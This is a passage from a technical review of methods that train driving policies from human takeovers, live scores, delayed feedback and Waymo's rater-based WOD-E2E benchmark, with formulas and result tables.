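Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes, the two actions point in opposite directions and the takeover penalty is 2. If they differ only slightly in steering, the penalty is close to 0. The formula misses differences in strength. If the policy brakes gently and the human brakes hard, the penalty is 0 because both actions point in the same direction. In a single run without a penalty for takeovers, the success rate of Huang and colleagues' method fell from 85% to 32%.

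### Results with people at the controls

Peng and colleagues tested PVP in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates random road layouts. The car had to reach its destination through heavy traffic, obstacles and parked vehicles. People supervised the training with a keyboard, and the trained policies then drove alone on 50 new layouts. Soft actor-critic and TD3, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned from the simulator's reward. Intervention weighted regression (IWR) is a form of cloning that gives extra weight to actions from takeovers.

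| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a human | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Soft actor-critic | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.07 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 0.05 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 0.47 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 0.14 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 0.86 |

Soft actor-critic came close to PVP's success rate, so the main advantage of human supervision here is faster and safer training. PVP needed one twenty-fifth as many steps and had about 77 crashes during training, compared with about 2,760 for soft actor-critic and 1,740 for TD3. Without temporal-difference learning, PVP's success rate fell to 0.22, which suggests that the driving data that HG-DAgger discards is valuable.

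In CARLA, PVP reached a success rate of 0.73 after 24,000 steps, of which a human drove 6,600. IWR reached 0.60, HG-DAgger 0.47 and HACO 0.40, while TD3 never completed a route in a million steps. Sampling the two buffers in proportion to their size cut PVP's success rate to 0.33. The policies were trained and tested in the same town.

These comparisons are less precise than they look. Supervising takes time, so the team ran the human-guided methods fewer times than the others and reported no spread for HG-DAgger, IWR or HACO. Each result also comes from the checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) that did best in testing, which makes every method look better and probably helps unstable ones most.

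HACO's success rate varies widely with the set-up. In MetaDrive, Peng and colleagues measured a rate of 0.36 with a steering wheel, 0.14 with a keyboard and zero with a gamepad, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.82 in the same simulator. A ranking of methods from one study may therefore not hold for other supervisors and controls.

### Applying one takeover to several future states

A policy that makes a mistake is likely to repeat it a moment later. If it steers towards a parked car and the supervisor corrects it, the policy still hasn't learned what to do half a second closer, because the supervisor never let it get there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predictions to fill this gap.

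Once a second, the program predicts the car's path over the next ten steps and shows it to the supervisor as a row of dots. If the path seems likely to end badly, the supervisor takes over. At each step the supervisor drives, the program predicts the next L states the car would have reached by repeating the policy's action. It then adds a comparison for the current state and each predicted state, marking the human's action as better than the policy's.

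The policy learns from these comparisons through a contrastive loss, of the kind used for clips of driving:

loss = −ln σ(β[ln π(a_h|s̃) − ln π(a_n|s̃)]),

where s̃ is the current or a predicted state, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is 0.1. The policy also clones the human's actions in the states the human actually drove through.

The horizon L is a compromise. If it is too short, the comparisons leave out dangerous states that the policy may reach. If it is too long, the human's action no longer fits. A sharp turn to the left may be right now and still right 0.4 seconds later, but after two seconds it could be too late to avoid the parked car. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how much worse the learned policy is than the human:

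J(human) − J(policy) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

J is expected return, and ε measures how far training is from matching the human on the comparisons. δ_pref measures how far the actions in the comparisons differ from those the human and the policy would choose in the predicted states, and grows with L. δ_dist measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the policy visits, and shrinks as L grows. The bound explains why a medium horizon should work best, but it doesn't give the length. The full version is also very loose, because it multiplies the errors by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

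In MetaDrive, the best horizon was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. With real people supervising, the method reached a success rate of 0.76 after 10,000 steps, of which a human drove 2,900. PVP reached 0.46 with 4,900 human-driven steps. The session took 12 minutes.

A program also acted as supervisor, applying the same takeover rule to every method, so the display could not account for the difference in results. The new method reached a success rate of 80% in 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56% in 10,000. The supervising program succeeded 83% of the time. Cloning alone reached 42% and the contrastive loss alone 4%, so the method needs both. *TakeAD* (2025) also got its best results from a combination, DAgger-style cloning followed by preference learning from takeovers.

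Predicting the car's path with a simple physics model instead of a perfect simulator lowered the success rate only from 0.81 to 0.78, even though the model assumed all other vehicles stood still. That assumption is reasonable for predictions of a second or less, but it would be riskier for a left turn across fast traffic.

The moments before a takeover can also be useful. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model that describes its next manoeuvre in words before choosing a path. No one had demonstrated the right action for the second before each takeover, so the team supplied only a correct verbal instruction, such as to stop to avoid a collision. Together with further training in reconstructed takeover scenes, these instructions raised the driving score to 89.72, which was 4.93 points above an earlier model. The supervisor was a program that had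 full knowledge of the simulator and triggered takeovers by fixed rules, without the fatigue that can affect a human.

### When the supervisor makes mistakes

All these methods treat the human's action as the right one. Peng and colleagues put a limit on how much unwanted driving can happen during training:

expected discounted number of unwanted actions ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

In this formula, κ is the share of steps on which the policy does something unwanted and the supervisor fails to step in, ε is the supervisor's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps they drive.

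Suppose κ is 0.1%, ε is 1% and the supervisor drives 37% of the time, as in the MetaDrive test. Then κ + εψ is 0.47%, mostly from the supervisor's own driving errors. If the supervisor later drives only 5% of the time and κ stays the same, the total falls to 0.15%, two thirds of it from missed problems. As the policy improves, the supervisor's attention therefore comes to matter more than their driving skill.

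Huang and colleagues add a fallback for poor human driving, in a method called PE-RLHF (physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback). The fallback is a pair of standard traffic models, which need no training. The intelligent driver model sets the acceleration:

acceleration = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)^η − (s*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed it would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* is the gap it wants. η controls how quickly acceleration fades as the car nears v₀. Suppose the car is driving at half its preferred speed, η is 4 and s* is 17 metres. With a gap of 34 metres, it accelerates at 69% of its maximum. At 17 metres, it roughly holds its speed, and at 10 metres it brakes at almost twice the strength of its maximum acceleration. The second model, MOBIL, changes lanes if the benefit to the car, plus a weighted benefit to the drivers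 behind, exceeds a threshold.

When the supervisor takes over, several Q networks estimate the value of the human's action and of the fallback's action. The car takes the human's action if the average estimate for it is higher by at least a small margin, and the fallback's action otherwise. These networks learn from the simulator's reward, so the method still depends on a hand-written reward, even though the policy itself learns without one.

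The team compared supervisors with at least 20 hours of experience in the simulator with amateurs who had less than one hour.

| Supervisor | Method | Safety violations in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | HACO | 37 | 0.82 |
| Experienced | PE-RLHF | 17 | 0.85 |
| Amateur | HACO | 166 | 0.75 |
| Amateur | PE-RLHF | 35 | 0.83 |

The fallback helped amateurs most. Huang and colleagues also prove that the human and fallback together do at least as well as the fallback alone, but in practice this depends on accurate value estimates. The guarantee is also weak, because the traffic models succeeded on only 31% of drives by themselves. They often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles and traffic cones because they were designed mainly for moving traffic.

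With experienced supervisors, the program chose the human's action in 60 to 70% of cases throughout training. With amateurs, the share started out similar but fell almost to zero after about 25,000 steps. Huang and colleagues suggest that the amateurs may have become tired or inconsistent. The value networks' estimates may also have been wrong in situations that arose later in training, and the share alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

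### The strain of supervising

Peng and colleagues asked five students to rate how relaxed they felt while training a policy, with 5 as the best score. Ratings averaged 4.7 for PVP, 4.5 for IWR, 3.2 for HG-DAgger and 2.3 for HACO. The students found it stressful when the car jittered, did something unexpected or stopped doing what they had already taught it.

This strain can also make training less effective. PVP's policy always chooses the same action in the same state, which makes it easier to anticipate. When the team added randomness, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do to encourage exploration, supervisors reported that the car swerved too suddenly for them to respond. In CARLA, the supervisors had to drive for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600, and the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.20.

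The ratings come from a handful of people aged 20 to 30 with gaming experience. Sessions lasted at most an hour, with at least three hours of rest between them. The study therefore provides little evidence about a safety driver who watches a nearly perfect car for a whole shift.

Cai and colleagues try to reduce the supervisor's effort by displaying the car's predicted path, so the supervisor doesn't have to guess what it will do next. This makes it easier to step in early, but the supervisor still has to watch the whole time.

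### Policies that ask for help

A policy could instead hand control to the supervisor when it needs help. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks and hands over control when their actions differ too much. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) does so in situations that seem unfamiliar or risky, and keeps the amount of human help within a set limit.

The threshold for asking is hard to set, because one that is too low makes the car call constantly and one that is too high makes it call too late. HG-DAgger learns the threshold from takeovers. Each time the supervisor steps in, the program records how much an ensemble of networks disagrees. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, which come from the most fully trained policies. In simulation, cars that started in states above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it, and left the road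 20 times as often. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but suggested that a car could use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

Cai and colleagues directly compared methods in MetaDrive with real people. After 10,000 steps, EnsembleDAgger had a success rate of 0.36 with 3,800 human-driven steps, and ThriftyDAgger had 0.45 with 3,200. PVP did about as well as ThriftyDAgger but used 4,900 human-driven steps, while predictive preference learning reached 0.76 with 2,900.

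Counting human-driven steps understates how much of the supervisor's time could be saved, because a supervisor could do other things while waiting for a request. But the networks can agree and still be wrong. If they all make the same error about the speed of an oncoming lorry, the car won't request help. Peng and colleagues object that relying on these requests puts people in the car at risk, since they don't fully control when to step in. On public roads, requests for help therefore seem better suited to adding information than to replacing a watchful supervisor.

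### From simulators to real vehicles

Most of these results come from simulators, where nobody is injured if the supervisor fails to take over. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in the real world, without a reward or any earlier training. One task was to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front of the robot. The other was to follow a person at a set distance and stop when they stopped.

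The method, PVP4Real, combines PVP with cloning of the supervisor's actions, which keeps the policy close to human behaviour. Training took no more than 15 minutes, even in the navigation task, where the policy learned directly from colour and depth images. But a robot that follows a pedestrian moves at walking pace, so its supervisor has far more time to react than someone supervising a car at 50 km/h. Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where people can't recognize danger and respond quickly.

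Researchers can collect takeovers from cars already on the road, without a special training session. Ren and colleagues collected 11,162 from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. More than a third involved navigation, such as a missed turn, and another third involved lane changes. Because drivers may take over late or without good reason, the team didn't simply imitate the takeovers.

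They trained a network to score possible paths for each scene. It learned to favour paths close to good human driving, and to lower the scores of paths recorded just before a takeover relative to alternatives, which included variations on the policy's own plans and earlier versions of the driver's correction. For scenes in the six seconds before a takeover, they replaced the recorded path with the best alternative if it scored clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases. They then trained the policy to copy the resulting paths.

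In 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, the original policy succeeded 70.9% of the time. Copying the recorded drives raised this to 75.3%, and copying the selected paths raised it to 81.6%. When other cars cut in, copying the recorded drives reduced success from 86.9% to 84.9%, while copying the selected paths raised it to 92.7%. In the 47 scenes with left turns across traffic, success rose from 43% to 64% with the recorded drives and 72% with the selected paths. Other road users repeated their recorded movements in every scene, so the results don't show how people would respond to the updated cars, or whether drivers would take over less often.

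## Feedback that arrives late

Human feedback lags behind the driving by times ranging from a fraction of a second for live scores to several days for reviewers' labels. Ren and colleagues had to allow for late takeovers, which are one example of this delay.

### Matching a score to the right moment

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches a policy act and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat each press as a judgment of what the policy has just done rather than a reward to add up over the whole drive. The program learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the person's score for taking action a in state s, and the policy picks the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't plan further ahead, because the person has presumably already considered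 where the action leads. If nobody presses a key, the program learns nothing from that step.

When a policy acts several times a second, people can't score one action before the next begins. TAMER therefore uses a delay distribution f(x), the probability density that a press refers to what happened x seconds earlier. If a step began t₂ seconds before the press and ended t₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

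credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂.

Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds, so f is zero below that. Suppose a car takes 10 steps a second and f is uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. When a passenger presses "bad", the two most recent steps get no credit, the four before them get 0.25 each, and older steps get none. The program then compares the score, −1, with the weighted average of its predictions for those four steps. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, the average is −0.1 and the error is −0.9, so the update lowers the average. If only one of the steps contained the lurch, the other three are wrongly penalized. Later scores can correct this, because similar steps will also come before presses of "good".

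Knox and Stone used this distribution in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained the car, which acted about every 0.15 seconds. On average, their cars reached the top sooner than those trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned to learn within three attempts. For the first five attempts, they also beat a version tuned over 20 attempts, which then caught up.

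The right distribution depends on what people wait for before they react. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network and asked nine people to train it on a bowling video game. For every recent step, training minimizes

loss = w · [H(s, a) − h]²,

where h is the score and w is the probability that the score refers to that step. After 15 minutes of training, six of the nine policies bowled better than the people who had trained them.

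The network learned better with a uniform distribution of feedback delays up to 4 seconds than with a distribution that peaks at about 0.3 seconds. Warnell and colleagues think this is because people tended to watch the pins fall before giving a score, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The uniform distribution puts about half its weight on that range, and the peaked one puts less than 1% there.

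When the car pulls into a gap, passengers may also wait to see whether the oncoming driver brakes before they score it. A window from 0.2 to 4 seconds would include these late scores, but at 10 steps a second it spans 38 steps, so each step gets less than 3% of the credit. The program would then need many more scores to work out which step the passengers disliked.

### Scores that depend on earlier behaviour

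Even a perfectly timed score can mislead, because people judge a learner against its past behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, using a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. Participants scored every step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the forbidden cells, took a detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The average score for its first step in that round was +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the detour and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

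TAMER would treat these scores as contradictory labels for one action. MacGlashan and colleagues instead interpret a score as an estimate of the advantage, A = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V is the expected return from following that policy from the start. Suppose braking very late has an expected return of 2, braking slightly late 6 and braking on time 10. For a policy that nearly always brakes very late, V is about 2, so braking slightly late has an advantage of about +4. Once the policy brakes on time, V is about 10 and the same action has an advantage of about −4. The advantage of a good action falls towards zero as the policy settles on it, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

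Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each score f to change the policy's parameters θ directly:

e ← λe + ∇ ln π(a | s), then θ ← θ + αfe.

The gradient ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and α is the step size. To allow for reaction time, s and a come from a fixed number of steps before the score. The eligibility trace e is a running record of recent actions, in which older ones fade at a rate set by λ. A single score therefore also affects the actions before the one it was meant for.

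MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. With λ = 0.95, an action's weight in the trace halves roughly every 0.45 seconds. For a special score of +4, they set λ to 0.9999, so the weight takes almost four minutes to halve, which lets the trainer praise a whole sequence of actions at once. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but tended to forget earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would work with ordinary users.

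The eligibility trace also gives earlier actions scores meant for later ones. If every score equals the advantage, these misdirected scores add noise but no systematic error, because a policy's advantages in any state average to zero over the actions it might take. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a variant of COACH converges under that condition. A passenger who only ever complains would break the condition, because their scores would average less than zero.

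The fixed delay also needs adjusting for each task and trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combines COACH with deep networks, found that a delay of just over a second worked, about five times the delay used for the robot.

### Scoring a human driver with a second wheel

*ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Littman and Papakipos, 2019) applied live scoring to driving without letting the policy make dangerous mistakes. A person drove a simulated car well for 20 minutes, swerved from side to side for another 20, and spent the last 20 drifting to the edge of the road and returning. A "backseat driver" scored the deliberately bad driving by turning a steering wheel in the direction the car should have steered more.

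The program divides each correction c by the largest one recorded, so it lies between −1 and 1. The score is then

- 1 − |c| if the correction points the same way as the driver's steering, or is no more than 5 degrees;
- −|c| otherwise.

If the driver is steering left and the backseat driver asks for 0.3 more to the left, the score is 0.7. If the backseat driver asks for 0.3 to the right, it is −0.3. The policy learns its steering angle from the camera image by minimizing

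loss = score × (driver's angle − policy's angle)².

A positive score pulls the policy towards the driver's angle, and a negative one pushes it away.

Beck and colleagues describe no correction for the backseat driver's reaction time, but the steering wheel avoids part of the problem. When the car is drifting to the right, the backseat driver holds their wheel to the left. The score turns positive as soon as the driver also steers left, before the backseat driver has had time to react. With a slider from bad to good, the backseat driver would first have to notice the change. The wheel doesn't help when the required correction changes direction. If the car swerves across the middle of the lane while the backseat driver is still holding their wheel to the left, the program will reward steering further left, which is now the wrong way. The team used about two images per second, so a half-second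 lag would attach a score to the image after the one it was meant for.

Averaged over three training runs, the policy drove more than 1.5 times as long before crashing or leaving the road as a policy cloned from only the positively scored driving. The bad examples were therefore useful despite any lag. But the study covers only lane following in a simulator, and the team didn't shift the scores in time to measure how much the lag mattered. The loss also has the same weakness as HACO's. If a state has only negative examples, the policy can keep reducing the loss by moving further from the driver's angle, even if that also moves it away from the correct angle.

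### When the supervisor waits

A supervisor's delay is harder to correct for than a reaction time because it varies so much. Some mistakes become visible only as they build up, and a supervisor who has learned to trust the car may give it a chance to recover. If the car has drifted towards a tree by the time they brake, the recording shows how to avoid hitting the tree but not how to prevent the drift.

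*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also learns from the driving before a takeover. It marks the steps just before the takeover as bad and the driving the supervisor left alone as good. On a real and simulated driving task, EIL learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

These labels are wrong when the supervisor takes over late. Suppose EIL marks the last five steps before the takeover as bad, but the car began to drift 25 steps before it. The first 20 steps of the drift then count as good driving. Marking the last 30 steps would cover the whole drift, but the policy would also learn to avoid five steps of ordinary driving.

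Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, replace the fixed labels with a learned cost function. Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), assumes that the supervisor has a private sense of how bad each action is and takes over when the total for recent steps passes a threshold:

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α,

where c* is the private cost, w is the number of earlier steps that count and α is the threshold. If a drift costs 0.1 per step, an alert supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 takes over on the sixth step, and a distracted one with a threshold of 2 on the 21st. Swerving into oncoming traffic might cost more than 2 in one step, in which case both would act at once.

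People can't report such a threshold as a number, so the supervisor grades each takeover by how far things had gone:

| Grade | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The car has made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly |
| 2 | The car will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot or has missed a clear chance to finish |
| 3 | The drive will end in failure unless someone acts immediately |
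| 4 | The car has crashed, or the supervisor can no longer prevent it |

The supervisor can assign these grades after all the driving is over. They also grade driving without a takeover, for the point where they would have stepped in at the time.

The program counts a takeover segment as worse than an untouched one only if the takeover segment's grade is at least as high. For example, a segment that ends in a takeover at grade 3 has a cost above the third threshold. An untouched segment at grade 2 stayed below the second threshold, or the supervisor would have stepped in, so the takeover segment must have the higher cost. But a takeover at grade 1 shows only that the cost passed the first threshold. An untouched segment at grade 3 could have a cost near zero or well above that threshold, so the pair adds nothing to the training loss.

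LfDI trains its cost function c(s, a) on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, using summed costs in place of summed rewards. Ordinary driving appears in both kinds of segment, while a drift appears mostly before takeovers, so the cost should come to rest on the drift. The full loss is

L_cost = β · L_pref + [c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖]²,

where L_pref is the loss on the comparisons and β is its weight. In the other term, the program takes the supervisor's action a*, adds random noise ε and trains the cost to equal the size of the noise. If the noise changes the steering by 0.3, the cost should be 0.3. This gives the costs a definite scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

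The policy π then learns from

L_policy = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖².

The term on the right is ordinary cloning and applies only where the supervisor drove. The cost term applies everywhere, including the steps before a takeover, where nobody demonstrated a better action. Both losses include a small penalty on large network weights.

### Results with late takeovers

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it. "Ordinary comparisons" means that people compared at least as many pairs of segments as there were takeovers.

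| Method | Four-lane highway | Roundabout | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

On the highway, LfDI also drove 80% further than HG-DAgger, which learns only from the supervisor's own driving. EIL drove fastest but failed on every drive. Zhu and colleagues explain that EIL treats driving without a takeover as good, which is far too optimistic when supervisors take over late.

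The left-turn results give much weaker support. LfDI's failure rate was only five percentage points below HG-DAgger's, and each figure has a standard deviation of about four points. The two methods completed 51% and 52% of the turns. The simulator may partly explain these results, because its other cars sometimes crash into each other and block the junction.

Some of the gain on the highway came from extra driving that nobody supervised, in which the program graded every failure 4. Without this data, LfDI's failure rate rose from 0.34 to 0.50, and 0.50 is the fairer figure to compare with HG-DAgger's 0.85. The noise term mattered more, since 99% of drives failed without it.

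Accurate grades also mattered. During training, the program gave supervisors a target grade and raised the target as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. When the team used these target grades instead of the ones supervisors reported, the failure rate rose to 0.58. That is still better than the other methods, so even rough grades helped. But supervisors were also sometimes late without being asked to be, because they failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover.

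None of the driving tests isolates the effect of delay, so the team measured it on a simulated humanoid robot, where a program used an expert policy and a known cost to decide when to take over. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the takeovers came. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, and the robot failed about three times as often with high delay as with low. LfDI reached 3,863 on the high-delay data, which recovered more than half of the drop between low and high delay. Late takeovers are therefore worse training data even when there are just as many of them, although a program's delays may not resemble a tired person's.

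A supervisor who was late because they were distracted may also misjudge what they missed. If they give a minor mistake grade 3, the program will rank that segment above driving without an intervention that may have been worse. LfDI also assumes the supervisor's own driving deserves no penalty, and it ignores mistakes made before the window. The highway result required more than 2,200 takeovers, and a third of the drives still failed.

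### Labels that come days later

When reviewers take days to label recorded drives, their labels describe stale data, which means driving by a policy that training has since changed.

When the policy changes before feedback arrives, some labels stay accurate better than others. If a reviewer records that the car cut across a corner, that remains true whatever the policy does now. A score relative to the policy's usual behaviour can become wrong. Praise for braking only slightly late makes sense while the policy usually brakes very late, but if the policy has since learned to brake on time, the praise may teach it to brake later. Scores for a whole drive can also go out of date, because they depend on what the old policy did after each action. For example, pulling into a tight gap may be safe only for a policy that then accelerates hard.

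For methods that learn from the policy's own choices, a standard correction is to weight each old action by how much more or less likely it has become:

weight = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

If Monday's policy entered a certain gap 20% of the time and Friday's does so 2% of the time, a label for entering it gets a weight of 0.1. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for its actions. If each of the 26 actions in a left turn is 10% less likely than before, the drive's weight is 0.9²⁶, or about 0.06, and if each is 10% more likely, the weight is about 12. A few old drives can then dominate the training. Weighting also can't provide labels for situations that only the new policy reaches, and Christiano and colleagues' Pong policy lacked such labels.

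None of the driving studies above tests slow labelling directly. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) studies a close parallel in hotel pricing. A program sets room prices and sees new bookings immediately, but guests cancel or change them 1 to 14 days later. The simplest approach is to hold each decision in a buffer and learn from it only once its full result is known.

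The alternative is a provisional label. Shen and Jaillet fitted a model of customer choice to past bookings and used it to predict the cancellations and changes. The program can then learn at once from

Q target = immediate revenue + predicted later revenue + γ max Q(s′, a′).

In a simulator based on 61,619 real bookings, there was no detectable difference between waiting and using provisional labels in stable conditions. When demand or competition changed after training, using provisional labels earned significantly more in five of ten test conditions, by up to 12.4%, but less in some others. When customers behaved in ways the choice model couldn't represent, using provisional labels earned 1.4 to 2.6% less in all three tests.

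A constant error in the provisional labels can accumulate because Q sums future rewards. If each label is wrong by up to ε, the Q-values can be wrong by up to about ε/(1 − γ).

A driving team could likewise train on predictions of reviewers' scores. The hotel results suggest that this is worthwhile only if waiting for the real scores does significant harm and the prediction model captures what reviewers care about. Where the predictions are wrong, the policy will learn from the wrong score until the real one arrives. The team should therefore replace each predicted score with the real one when it can. Shen and Jaillet kept their predicted labels, but they advise going back to waiting for real feedback if the predictions become less accurate.

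### When the car sees the road late

Late labels slow down training, but a finished policy runs without them. Late observations affect the driving itself, because the policy must act on a scene that has already changed. If sensors and computers take 0.3 seconds to process an image, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres before its policy receives the image.

Knowing only the old image isn't enough, because where the car is now also depends on what it has done since. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, describe the standard solution, which is to enlarge the state. With a delay of Δ steps, the policy receives

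x_t = (s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1}),

the last state it saw and every action since. Ordinary reinforcement learning works again with this enlarged state, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible actions, a delay of three steps multiplies it by 125 and a delay of ten steps by almost 10 million.

Lee and colleagues reduce this number by merging enlarged states that lead to the same belief about the present. On a grid, for example, moving left and then forward ends in the same cell as moving forward and then left, so the policy can treat the two histories alike. If actions always have predictable results, there are no more merged states than original ones, and merging doesn't change which policy is best. In traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable, two histories rarely lead to exactly the same belief, so the program can merge only those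 that nearly match. This may lower the return, but only by a limited amount.

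## Human ratings as a test and as a training reward

In most of the studies described so far, each team chose its own test roads and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. In 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo released a shared test based on human ratings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 scenes, each a 20-second piece of a real drive. A policy receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. It then plans a path for the next five seconds. The test is open-loop, so no car follows the planned path.

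Waymo deliberately chose rare scenes. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, its selection programs kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The scenes fall into 11 types, including construction zones, cyclists, debris and cars that cut in. Waymo published the ratings for 479 validation scenes and withheld the ratings for 1,505 test scenes. The 2,037 training scenes have no ratings.

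### How people rated the paths

In each rated scene, a labeller picks the moment when the hazard is visible and the car has just begun to respond. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 paths from that point, and a program narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The labeller chooses three, of which at least one has to be good and the others should show different, possibly worse behaviour. Raters can play the scene forward to see how each path fits with what other road users did next.

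Every path starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault.

| Criterion | Typical fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Braking suddenly or without need | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating or changing lanes without need | 1 |

These deductions are weights, much like those in a hand-written reward. If raters apply them literally, a path whose only fault is a collision keeps 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and hesitates. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults, and most crashes probably involve several, but the extra deduction is up to them.

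Rating paths against fixed criteria leaves less room for taste than asking people which ride they would prefer. The ratings therefore measure how well a path meets Waymo's standard, which may differ from what passengers want. Xu and colleagues don't report how often two raters agree.

### From three ratings to one score

A new plan will rarely match a rated path exactly, so the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) gives it credit for coming close. Compared with a path that raters gave s points, the plan earns

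s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0), where d = max(Δ_lng/τ_lng, Δ_lat/τ_lat).

Δ_lng is how far the plan is ahead of or behind the rated path, Δ_lat is how far it is to the side, and the two τ values are tolerances. When the rated path starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink at lower starting speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s.

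A program takes the best result among the three rated paths at three seconds and again at five seconds. It then averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4. According to Waymo, the final score is an average over the 11 scene types, so a scene of an uncommon type counts more than a scene of a common type.

Suppose a plan runs alongside a path rated 10, with the tolerances at full scale. After three seconds it is 1.2 metres to one side, which is 1.2 times the tolerance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. After five seconds it is 1.5 metres to the side, which is within the tolerance, so it scores 10. The plan's overall score is the average, about 8.2. If the car had started at walking pace, the tolerances would be smaller, so the same errors would score 0.4 and 2.2, and the plan would get the minimum of 4.

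The score drops quickly outside the tolerances. A plan that exceeds them by 40% at both times gets 4, even if it is compared with a path rated 10. A plan that turns into oncoming traffic also gets 4, as does a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated paths.

An advantage of taking the best match over averaging people's preferences is that it doesn't reward a compromise between them. In one of Waymo's examples, the rated paths either stay in the lane or change lanes, and a model that drives fast between them gets the minimum score. The same rule would penalize a car that stops half out of its lane behind a delivery van, even if raters were evenly split between passing and waiting.

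### Does a higher score mean better driving?

Xu and colleagues first checked that the score rises with changes that should improve a model. Their baseline scored 7.14 on an internal set of rare scenes. Training it on the new dataset raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several plans raised it to 7.39. The models rank in the expected order, but the gains are small and don't show whether crashes would become less frequent.

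A later supplement, *WOD-E2E* (2026), describes a stronger check. The researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, then judged which path was best by collisions, progress and similar measures. Choosing by human rating gave the same path 82% of the time, while choosing by distance error gave it 51% of the time. This is good evidence for the ratings themselves, but the car stayed on paths that people had rated, so the check doesn't show how well a policy with a high RFS would drive.

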